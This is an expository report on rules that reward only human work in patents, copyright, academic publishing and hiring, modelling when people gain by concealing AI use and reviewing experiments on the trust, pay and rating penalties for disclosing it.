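# Rules that reward only human work, and the hiding of AI contributions

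## Which rules reward only human work, and what do they ask people to report?

A human-contribution condition is a rule that grants a right, credit or trust only if a person did the work, or a set part of it. Many institutions apply such rules when they give people something of value. A patent office grants an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, a copyright office registers an author's claim in a book or a picture, a journal publishes a paper under a researcher's name, and an employer hires the applicant who did best on a test. Some of these rules also require the person responsible to disclose that they used AI, and for what.

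The condition that work be human and the duty to report AI use are in tension when an honest report makes people lose what they applied for. That loss, whether of value, trust or a legal right, is the disclosure penalty. It gives people a reason for concealment, which means knowingly omitting or denying AI use that a rule requires them to report.

Rules requiring human contribution are much older than generative AI. In 1884 a defendant told the US Supreme Court that a photograph could not have an author because a camera had made it. The Court disagreed because a photograph can express its maker's own ideas. Much later, a federal appeals court allowed copyright in a book of revelations, supposedly from spiritual beings, only for the human selection and arrangement of the text. The same court held that a monkey could not register copyright in photographs it had taken. The U.S. Copyright Office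 relies on these cases in its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) when it applies the same requirement to AI.

AI has made borderline cases of human work common, because models now do a growing share of research, coding and writing. In a 2025 survey of just over 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature, 69% used AI tools frequently or occasionally, for tasks ranging from study design to data analysis (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, 2026). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to report whether a model proposed hypotheses, supplied critical ingredients of a proof or implemented the methods (*Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*). A human colleague who did those things could fairly claim to be a co-author.

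The organisers of the 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, screened submissions with an AI detector, which is software that estimates from a finished work whether AI produced it. They then announced that they would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. They could not settle another 123 (12.7%) from the text alone, so they would ask authors for evidence of "substantial human engagement" in those papers.

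### The rules in four fields

The table compares four sets of rules. The patent column draws on *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) wrote for its examiners, and the copyright column draws on the 2023 registration guidance. The academic publishing column uses recommendations from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), chiefly *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* and *Use of AI by Authors*. Employers have no common code, so the last column gives the rules of one company, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. These rules come from *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) and are more explicit than an applicant should expect elsewhere.

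| | US patents | US copyright | Medical journals | Hiring at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person gains | Exclusive right to an invention | A registered claim, covering only the human-made parts | Publication, and credit as an author | A place in the next round, perhaps a job |
| What the person must do | Conceive the invention | Determine the expressive elements | Meet four authorship criteria | Draft the application first; take tests and live interviews without AI unless told otherwise |
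| What the person must report | The human inventors; nothing about AI | AI material that is more than trivial, and the human contribution | Whether and how they used AI | Nothing separate, though Anthropic expects transparency |
| Who checks | The office presumes that the named inventors are the true ones | An examiner, working mainly from the application | The authors decide among themselves who qualifies | No checker named |
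| What follows a false report | No penalty specific to AI; ordinary patent law applies | The office may cancel the registration; a court may disregard it | Correction, or in some circumstances a finding of misconduct | No penalty named |

In US patent law, conception is the formation in an inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. In copyright law, human authorship requires that a person determined the expressive elements the law protects, such as the words of a poem and not just its subject. ICMJE requires an author to meet all four of its criteria: contributing substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafting the paper or reviewing it critically, approving the final version, and agreeing to be accountable for it.

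The row on checking matters most for what follows. In every column except the live interview, where the employer can watch the applicant think, checking depends largely on the word of the person who stands to gain.

### What the rules are for

These conditions still serve at least three purposes now that people can use AI, and what an honest applicant needs to do depends on the purpose.

Patents and copyright exist in large part to reward human effort. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors and inventors exclusive rights for a limited time in order to promote progress. An obvious objection to excluding AI work is that progress does not depend on who, or what, made it. The US Copyright Office heard this argument when it asked the public about AI. It received more than 10,000 comments, about half of which dealt with whether AI output should qualify for copyright. Some commenters said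 that protecting it would encourage more works and so benefit the public. Others feared that large amounts of AI material would weaken people's incentive to create. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the Office concluded that the law needed no change. The vast majority of commenters agreed that purely AI-generated material should stay outside copyright.

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), notes that the Copyright Office also supports the human-authorship rule by pointing to the statute's provisions on duration, transfer and inheritance. These presuppose an author who can sign documents and who eventually dies. The Supreme Court declined to review the rule on March 2, 2026, so it still stands, but the Court could take up the question in a later case.

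Academic publishers are concerned instead with who is responsible for a paper. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that contributors must be able to understand, justify and defend the particular claims in their part of the work, and that models lack this capacity, which he calls authorial warrant.

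Levy argued in 2025 that no human can answer for the whole of a paper from a very large collaboration, so a model's inability to do so is a poor reason to exclude it. Mirończuk replies that responsibility should be required for each claim and not for the paper as a whole. That seems right, and ICMJE's wording is already close to this, since each author agrees to see that questions about any part are properly investigated, not to answer them all in person. But this creates a problem for disclosure, because reporting AI use doesn't show whether an author can take responsibility for a claim. An author can truthfully report that a model suggested the citations without having read them, or understand every line and not report the model's help.

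Employers mostly want to measure a person's ability. In February 2025 Anthropic's application form asked candidates not to use AI assistants because the company wanted to evaluate their "non-AI-assisted communication skills". Candidates had to select "Yes" to confirm that they had read this and agreed. Willison (2025) recorded the wording. By July the company let applicants use Claude to polish drafts they had written themselves and to prepare for interviews, but it kept the ban for take-home tests and live interviews.

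Anthropic may permit Claude for a given coding challenge, which partly concedes the objection that a test without Claude measures the wrong thing because the company's staff use it every day. Where Anthropic bans Claude, the argument for the ban is that candidates' scores are no longer comparable if only some of them use a model.

### Three kinds of rule

These purposes help explain why institutions have different rules. Some forbid AI, some allow it if people report it, and some allow it but grant no rights over what it contributed.

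Outright bans suit tests of ability, where disclosing AI use doesn't make the result useful. If a job candidate admits that a model wrote the code, the employer has still learned little about the candidate. A ban also leaves people no safe way to report AI use afterward, because they would be admitting that they broke the rule. Bans are rare in publishing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) found that only 27 of 5,114 leading journals prohibited authors from using AI as of January 2025.

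Far more journals, 3,556, allowed AI on condition that authors disclosed it. Only two allowed it freely. Disclosure rules help make clear who is responsible, since authors stay answerable for the work and readers learn which parts to check more carefully. In principle authors lose nothing by reporting AI use, but it is hard to say which uses are worth reporting. Mirończuk describes a proposal by the research ethicists Resnik and Hosseini, who would make disclosure mandatory when the use is intentional and substantial, optional for help such as editing or brainstorming, and unnecessary for incidental uses such as a suggested phrase. ICLR sets its rules by task. For example, it requires authors to report help with translation or with interpreting results, but only recommends reporting help with editing or with drafting parts of the paper. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR (2025) announced that it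 would reject without review papers that made extensive use of language models and did not disclose it.

Copyright is the clearest example of a rule that allows people to use AI but doesn't protect what the AI contributes. In 2023 the Copyright Office accepted a graphic novel as copyrightable because a person had written the text, but it refused to protect the individual images, which the AI service Midjourney had generated. By design, the more AI-generated material an applicant truthfully reports, the less protection the applicant receives.

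Patent rules are similar to copyright rules, though not identical. The USPTO treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and does not exclude the AI's contribution. AI help does not count against the applicant if a person conceived the invention, but if no person did, the applicant has no one to properly name as inventor. The patent rule is therefore closer to all or nothing than the copyright rule, and applicants can apply it without having to tell the office anything about AI.

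### Why people leave AI out

A missing statement about AI use is not always concealment, though it looks suspicious because so much depends on what people report. People who lie or are strategically vague are concealing their use of AI. Others leave it out by mistake because they do not know that the rule applies to them. Others leave it out because no rule asks them to report it, which this report calls non-disclosure and which breaks no rule.

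Surveys rarely separate people who hid their AI use from people who were never asked to report it. One third of the researchers in the Springer Nature survey had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing. That third could include both authors who hid a model-written analysis from an editor who had asked and authors whose journal had no policy.

Lying is the simplest form of concealment to describe and the hardest to count. An applicant who confirms that they will not use AI on a test, and then uses it, has lied. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits papers for researchers, gives indirect evidence of concealment in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use and What Publishers Should (Not) Do About It* (2026). He reports a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts that authors had written or translated with AI, because they feared a detector or a discerning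 editor. Removing the traces is not in itself a false statement, but it is hard to see as innocent when the journal requires disclosure and the author submits without disclosing. Staiman is describing his clients, though, not a representative sample of researchers.

Strategic vagueness means saying something true, or nearly true, to reveal as little as possible. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined 13,867 disclosure statements from two computer science conferences and found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. According to the statement, a language model had only polished the writing and had played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. The submissions did not share authors, though Mohapatra and Pruthi had first suspected they did. A detector flagged the statement itself as AI-generated.

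They see a risk that such statements are performative, written to comply rather than to inform. That is plausible, but the statement may be accurate in many of the 95 cases, since polishing text was by far the most common use authors reported. A chatbot may have given the same paragraph to many people who asked for one. The duplicates are better evidence of indifference than of an intention to mislead.

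Many people also don't know that they have anything to report. Software companies have built AI into search, email and word processing, and Staiman notes that authors can use it there without being fully aware. The rules often give little guidance. Mohapatra and Pruthi read the policies of four major computing societies and found that none specified what details a disclosure should contain, and two said little more than that authors should disclose any use. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he reports AI only when it did something he could not have done himself. That is a reasonable guess if his journal doesn't specify which uses to report, but if it does and he has read the policy, he is closer to concealment than he probably thinks.

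Many people are never asked whether they used AI. In January 2025, 1,529 of the journals that He and Bu examined had no identifiable policy on authors' use of AI, though by October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Thirty of the 65 leading computer science conferences in Mohapatra and Pruthi's study had no disclosure policy in 2026. Under the USPTO's guidance, a patent applicant who names the human inventors doesn't have to mention the AI model they worked with.

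## When does hiding AI use pay better than reporting it?

When someone has already used AI and must fill in a form with a question about it, whether they gain by hiding it depends on four quantities. G is the value of what they want, such as a patent, a publication or a job. The share of G they keep if they disclose is d, so the disclosure penalty is (1 − d)G. The chance that they are caught hiding it is q, and F is the punishment they would then face on top of losing G.

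Disclosure is worth dG. Concealment is a gamble. With probability 1 − q the applicant keeps all of G, and with probability q they lose it and pay F. On average that is worth

(1 − q)G − qF, which equals G − q(G + F).

Concealment pays better when this exceeds dG, and rearranging gives

q < (1 − d)G / (G + F).

The right-hand side is the break-even detection rate. If checks catch a larger share of hidden AI use than this, an applicant who cares only about these payoffs will disclose it.

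If disclosure forfeits the whole right, worth 100, and the punishment for concealment is another 100, the break-even point is 100/200, so checks must catch half of all concealment. If disclosure forfeits only a tenth of the value (d = 0.9) and the punishment is 400, the break-even point is 10/500, so catching 2% is enough.

Most of that difference comes from the smaller disclosure penalty. Raising the punishment from 100 to 400 while disclosure still forfeits everything only lowers the break-even point from 50% to 20%. Cutting the disclosure penalty to a tenth of its size while leaving the punishment at 100 lowers it from 50% to 5%.

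Reporting is hardest to encourage under a ban, because someone who admits to breaking it may get the same punishment, F, as someone who is caught. Reporting is then worth −F and the break-even chance of detection rises to 100%, so hiding is better unless detection is certain. If the worst that can happen is losing the right, F is zero and the break-even chance equals the disclosure penalty. For example, a copyright applicant who would lose 30% of a work's value by declaring the AI material would gain more by hiding it if the chance of discovery were below 30%.

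The size of d depends on the audience as well as the rule. YouTube states that disclosing AI does not limit a video's reach or its ability to earn money, and Spotify makes a similar promise about ranking, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026). Audiences may still penalize disclosure. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that when a crowdfunding platform made creators disclose AI use, their projects became less likely to succeed, especially if they reported using AI heavily. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), by contrast, readers of research summaries gave higher ratings for trust and quality when they knew a model was involved. If that were typical, d would be above 1 and nobody would have a reason to hide AI use.

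The value of q depends on more than the accuracy of an AI detector, because someone has to run the check, the check has to flag the work, and the flag has to lead to a sanction. If an institution checks one work in ten, flags 60% of the AI-made work it checks, and imposes sanctions for half of those flags, q is 3%. That would be high enough to make reporting the better choice in the second case above, but far too low in the first.

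Where disclosure is voluntary and people face no consequences for staying silent, any penalty for disclosing makes silence the better choice. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. The detector attributed more than 25% of the text to AI in a fifth of them. None of the 14,419 included a statement to readers on whether it contained AI text.

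### What the formula leaves out

Silence on that scale fits the formula, but it does not show that the novelists calculated anything. In a study of freelancers, *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), the most common practice was to disclose AI use only if the client asked (39%). Only 7% said they would not disclose at all. Many thought AI was so widespread that raising the subject would be unnecessary or awkward. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists several influences that match terms in the formula, including detectability and what writers expect to gain or lose by disclosing. It also lists how often other people disclose, which the formula leaves out.

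The break-even calculation also leaves out conscience. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, models it as a personal loss, b, that an author bears for withholding a truthful statement. Subtracting b from the value of concealment lowers the break-even point to ((1 − d)G − b)/(G + F). If b is 10, the second worked case no longer needs any checks, but in the first, checks must still catch 45% of hidden AI use.

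There is some evidence that b is above zero. Fourie examined economics working papers from 24 series and found that about one in five of those from July to October 2026 disclosed AI use. A detector flagged only about one in seven of the disclosing papers as AI-written, so most of these authors reported AI use that the detector would not have revealed. Some may have done so because a series asked, or because admitting to AI-written code does an economist little harm.

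Fourie's model also implies that larger teams should disclose more, because co-authors share the stigma of disclosure while each faces the full consequences of not disclosing. The data do not support this. Disclosure was slightly more common in solo papers, and the difference disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist.

Writers may also feel least obliged to disclose AI use when readers most want them to. In an experiment with hypothetical cases, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers thought disclosure necessary more often than writers did. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less.

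The formula also treats every payoff as immediate. If concealers are discovered only after enjoying half the value of the right, they lose 50 instead of 100, and the break-even point in the first case rises from 50% to 67%. The loss from disclosing comes at once. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) points out that authors face any stigma as soon as a paper appears, before they can know whether it will matter. But time can also work against the concealer, because a 2% chance of discovery each year adds up to about 33% over twenty years.

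Reputation makes F differ from person to person. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it largely AI-generated. They also mention a romance author who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year. An author with that many pen names would lose little if readers stopped trusting one of them, but a scientist who has published many papers under one name could lose a great deal.

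Finally, the formula leaves out honest people whom a check wrongly accuses. If a check sometimes flags human work as AI work, people who used no AI also risk losing G and incurring F. Raising the punishment deters concealment, but it also harms each wrongly accused person more and reduces the advantage of having worked without AI.

### A model of creators on a platform

The formula assumes that the person has already used AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models creators who decide whether to use AI and then whether to admit it. The model covers content platforms such as YouTube, not legal rights. A creator caught hiding AI use still earns something from the work, whereas someone who loses a patent loses the whole right. The platform also takes a share of creators' revenue and sets its penalty to maximise its own income, while a patent examiner does neither.

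Each creator makes one piece of content. Without AI its quality is 1 and it costs c to make. With AI its quality is v, which can be higher or lower than 1, and the cost falls to δc, where δ is less than 1. Revenue rises with quality, and the platform keeps a share r.

Viewers value a piece labelled as AI at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences care more about authenticity than others. The platform's detector classifies a piece correctly with probability β, which is somewhere between a half and 1. When it catches undisclosed AI, viewers discount the piece again by a factor k, and the platform imposes a penalty p. The three choices are then worth:

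- no AI: (1 − r) − c
- AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc
- AI, concealed: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Here f takes the place of d in the simple formula, and β takes the place of q. A creator's choice depends on f. Creators with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, because a label would ruin the piece and getting caught would be worse. Those with tolerant audiences disclose their use of AI, because a label does them little harm. Those in between conceal it, because their audiences are forgiving enough to make the risk worth taking but not forgiving enough to make a label nearly harmless.

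Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with β = 0.6, k = 0.8, r = 0.3 and c = 0.5. If AI also halves the cost of production (δ = 0.5), their formulas give the results below. Penalties are in units of the revenue from one human-made piece.

| Quality of AI work (human work = 1) | Penalty that would end concealment | Penalty that is best for the platform | Creators using no AI | Creators concealing | Creators disclosing |
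|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

When AI work is only as good as human work, a small penalty stops concealment, and the platform gains by imposing it. At a quality of 1.5, the penalty drives some creators with hostile audiences back to working without AI. This benefits the platform because their concealed pieces attract less engagement on average than human work would. But the penalty also persuades creators with friendlier audiences to label their work, which hurts the platform because viewers always discount a labelled piece, while a concealed one avoids the discount four times in ten. The platform therefore sets the penalty below the level that would end concealment.

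At a quality of 2, every creator uses AI with or without a modest penalty. The penalty would only add labels and reduce engagement, so the best penalty for the platform is zero. With these numbers, at qualities of both 1.5 and 2, the platform would do even better if it dropped the duty to disclose and labeled only what its detector finds.

Wu and colleagues find that a platform gains from mandatory disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. Mandatory disclosure always reduces both the amount of unlabelled AI work and creators' total profit.

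Two assumptions make the model's results tidier than they would be on a real platform. A detector that is right 60% of the time would wrongly flag 40% of human work, but the model assumes those creators appeal successfully and at no cost. It also assumes viewers believe unlabelled work is human-made, even when three-quarters of creators are hiding their use of AI.

### What concealment does to everyone else

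Real audiences would probably learn from experience. If they knew that much unlabelled work contained AI and couldn't tell which, they would have reason to discount all unlabelled work, including work by people who hadn't used AI.

Economists call the general problem adverse selection, and *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth, so some withdraw them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw good cars.

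In Akerlof's example, the process destroys the market. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Sellers value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only cars of quality 1 or less are for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at any other price. Akerlof concludes that the harm from dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

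Suppose an employer would pay 100 for a report that a person wrote unaided and 60 for one that a model wrote. If half of the unlabelled reports come from models and the employer can't tell which, it will pay 80 for each. Someone who worked unaided then gets 20 less than if the employer could tell, and someone who hid their AI use gets 20 more than if they had disclosed it. If nine in ten come from models, the price falls to 64, so the person who hid AI use gains only 4 and the person who worked unaided loses 36. Greater suspicion lowers the price of unlabelled reports, which reduces both the gain from hiding AI use and the reward for working unaided.

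*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to universities. If committees can't separate a candidate's contribution from a model's, they may select skilled users of AI over skilled researchers. Disclosure would help the whole system but put the person who discloses at a disadvantage, so Castellacci and colleagues doubt that voluntary norms can solve the problem.

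The argument is weaker where people want the work for its own sake, since a good novel is good whoever wrote it. It is strongest in hiring and tenure, where evaluators use past work to predict what a person can do next.

Hiring also provides the best evidence. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on the online marketplace Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, employers valued a well-tailored application about as much as a bid $26 lower. Once the models were common, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total gains from trade fell by only about 1%, so the harm was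 mostly in who got the work. A study of cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026), found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. This reduces the problem if recruiters can recognise such letters.

The evidence from books is weaker. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Suspicion of AI authorship appeared in all eight book categories, but in only 4.4% of the reviews. The study measured complaints, not sales, but its results don't suggest that readers distrust every book.

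Chakrabarty and colleagues found that average revenue for novels with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. They attribute this to volume rather than distrust, because the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. Novels with no detected AI text made up 63% of the titles but earned 73% of the revenue, so buyers were not treating all books alike, even without labels.

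Honest workers could escape the discount if they could prove that they used no AI, but simply saying so is not proof. The full disclosure principle, which lecture notes from MIT present as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, depends on such proof. Sellers of good products prove their quality, and buyers then assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested how people react to statements about using a language model. They let 491 people in the UK spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of others who had done a counting task with a model's answers available. Participants destroyed 9.7% of the bonus when they could see that someone had not used the model, and 11.5% when the person only reported not using it. The gap is small, and the people reporting could not choose to say nothing, which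 may have made a denial look more suspicious than it would elsewhere. People who reported not using the model still lost much less than those who reported using it for all five tasks, who lost 32%.

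## What does it cost to admit using AI?

How much people gain by hiding AI use depends on d, the share of a work's value that they keep if they disclose it. Researchers estimate d by showing evaluators the same worker, or the same piece of work, with and without a statement about AI. Most of these experiments find a loss, ranging from under 3% of a rating scale to nearly half of a bonus. The loss depends on what the evaluators judge and how much of the work they think AI did.

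### Trust in the person

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. The more than 5,000 participants included hiring managers and investors, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

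Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not the audience already knew about the AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust still fell when people used gentler wording, such as saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed its output.

Being exposed by someone else reduced trust more than admitting AI use did. Schilke calls exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". This is a reason to disclose only if exposure is fairly likely.

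Schilke and Reimann think observers see AI use as illegitimate because it departs from how they expect people to do the work. They tested this in 2026 with written interviews and an experiment with short invented scenarios. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* they report that disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and then less authentic. None of these judgments is about the quality of the result, so good work alone may not restore trust.

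*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which suggest that getting help from AI hurts people's reputation at work more than getting other help does. A poster on an earlier version of the work, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes one experiment in which 1,203 people rated employees who got help from AI, from another source or from nobody. They thought the employees with AI help were lazier, less diligent and less competent than both other groups. Workers seem to expect this penalty. When another 497 people predicted how others would see them if they used an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard, they expected the AI tool to hurt their reputation.

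### Ratings of identical work

The penalty is much smaller when evaluators judge a text. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 1,970 people the same human-written health news article. Some copies included a disclosure that AI tools had assisted, and the researchers also varied the author's apparent race and gender. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing, and how likely they were to share it. The disclosure lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points, and the drop was about the same for every group of authors.

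About a fifth of participants misremembered whether they had seen the line, so attentive readers may react somewhat more strongly. The experiment also used only one article, and the line was vague enough to cover anything from a spelling check to a full draft.

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of Python code, which they believed another engineer had written with or without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The study is one of the larger tests on skilled workers.

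A study by Rae, cited in *LLM or Human?*, found the same split within one experiment. Readers trusted a text equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but they thought creators who used AI were less qualified and had put in less effort. If this pattern holds generally, admitting AI use should hurt a job applicant more than a journalist, because the employer is hiring for ability and the reader only wants the article.

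Fiction is a harder case because many readers care who wrote a story. Researchers including Justin Berg of the University of Michigan ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants thought less of creative writing when they learned that AI had written it or helped with it. This penalty persisted in nearly every variation of the experiments, and Berg calls it "incredibly 'sticky'" in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

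A much smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (2026), found that labels had no significant effect on readers' ratings of short fiction. Stories with a human label averaged 4.72 on an index of ratings, stories with an AI label 4.52, and stories with no label 4.37. The experiment had only about 250 readers, so a gap between two averages had to be roughly 0.4 points to be significant, and a penalty as small as the one for news can't be ruled out. Still, unlabelled stories scored lowest, so the results don't suggest that authors gain by leaving off the label.

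In *LLM or Human?*, readers gave higher ratings when they knew a model was involved. But Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, point out that readers who knew the source of each abstract also rated the human-written ones higher. Disclosure seems to have raised the ratings, whatever the source was. The 69 participants had all used language models, and they most often chose the version that a model had edited.

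### Pay

Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, measured how much pay workers lose when they use AI, across 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In one study, 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement. They had previously paid designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. They offered an average of $33 if the designer asked to use AI and they agreed, and $47 otherwise.

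That makes d about 0.7, a disclosure penalty of about 30%.

Bonuses fell further. When the worker had used AI, participants gave a freelancer $15 instead of $27 and a salaried designer $16 instead of $31. A long working relationship did not reduce the cut either, with a bonus of $40 instead of $53.

In the studies by Kim and colleagues, participants paid workers less for using AI because they thought those workers deserved less credit. The penalty appeared in the first study even though participants read that the job would take about an hour with or without AI, and it also appeared when the researchers held the quality of the work constant. It was smaller when a contract made it harder to justify cutting pay. Most of the studies were hypothetical, but the same effect appeared in the last two, which used real gig workers and real payments.

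In Niszczota and Grützner's bonus-destroying experiment, participants destroyed an average of 36% of a person's bonus when they could see that the person had used a model for all five counting tasks, and 32% when the person reported it. They also destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of people who had no access to a model, so AI accounts for 22 to 26 percentage points of the reduction. Responses varied widely, and at least half of participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus of someone who had used a model for all five tasks.

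### The more AI does, the more disclosure costs

In the same experiment, people who visibly used the model for one task lost 14% of their bonus, and the loss rose with each further task. When people reported their own use, the loss started at 15% for one task and rose more slowly. Admitting use therefore reduced the loss only for heavy users, and only slightly.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* that readers credited writers with less ownership even when the writers had used AI only for editing. In their review of this literature, Leysen and colleagues note that readers discount AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. They also cite evidence that an "AI-generated" label on a headline does harm mainly when readers take it to mean that AI did everything.

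Leysen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AI reviewers, which some conferences now use alongside human ones. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, where every submission must have a section on AI use. They changed only that section, using statements modelled on real ones, and had six AI reviewers rate the papers from 0 to 10. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. The table compares each statement with one reporting no AI use, across 23,652 reviews.

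| What the authors reported | Average change in rating | Reviewers with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| AI polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | None of 6 |
| AI wrote code | −0.03 to +0.09 | None of 4 |
| AI helped with methods and analysis | −0.05 to +0.05 | None of 4 |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments, and the authors reviewed each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
| AI did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

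For the three kinds of assistance, the data are consistent with a loss of at most about 0.2 points. Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave lower ratings when an agent had run the experiments, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant drop. When Leysen and colleagues averaged Jev's ratings, weighted by their probabilities, the loss was 0.73 points if the agent was named as ChatGPT and 0.32 if it was named as Claude.

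Small losses like these could decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. Because AI reviewers are inconsistent, some accepted papers were rejected when they were reviewed again without changes. When one accepted paper disclosed the use of an agent, the share rejected rose by a further 13 percentage points for Jev, 16 for Argon and 18 for Sonnet. When Argon and Sonnet had to write a review before rating, the increases were smaller, at 8 and 10 points, and the figure for Sonnet could be due to chance.

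Reviewers may have good reason to doubt experiments that an agent ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should make reviewers examine the evidence more closely, but these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. The reply is convincing for reviewers who have time to check. Reviewers in a hurry might sensibly treat agent-run work as riskier, though nothing in the experiment shows that it is.

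Leysen and colleagues used only one wording for each level of AI use, which limits what the experiment can show. The statement that AI did everything was the only admission of AI use without a sentence in which the authors took responsibility, so some of its penalty may be due to that omission. The agent statement was also blunter than most real ones. Of the 159 real statements that Leysen and colleagues sorted by level, 24 reported agent work, and most described AI as "assisting" or "helping".

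Instead of lying, authors can therefore simply describe an agent's work as help. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 news readers, trust and subscriptions fell after a detailed disclosure but not after a one-line notice. Both made readers check sources more often. The sample is small, and the result conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's finding that soft wording does not help, but it suggests that readers may penalize a full explanation of AI use more than a brief mention.

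Readers want disclosure most when it harms the writer most. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, a study with 727 participants, people thought disclosure was more necessary when the writer couldn't have done without the AI or had put its text directly into the work. The writer's effort had no significant effect.

### Do these penalties carry over to real decisions?

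Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026) has some of the best evidence from a real job. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI model, which they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and the scores affected who would get a second job at double the pay.

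For some workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the first, and their accuracy was 76.4% rather than 79.1%. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good records did not help.

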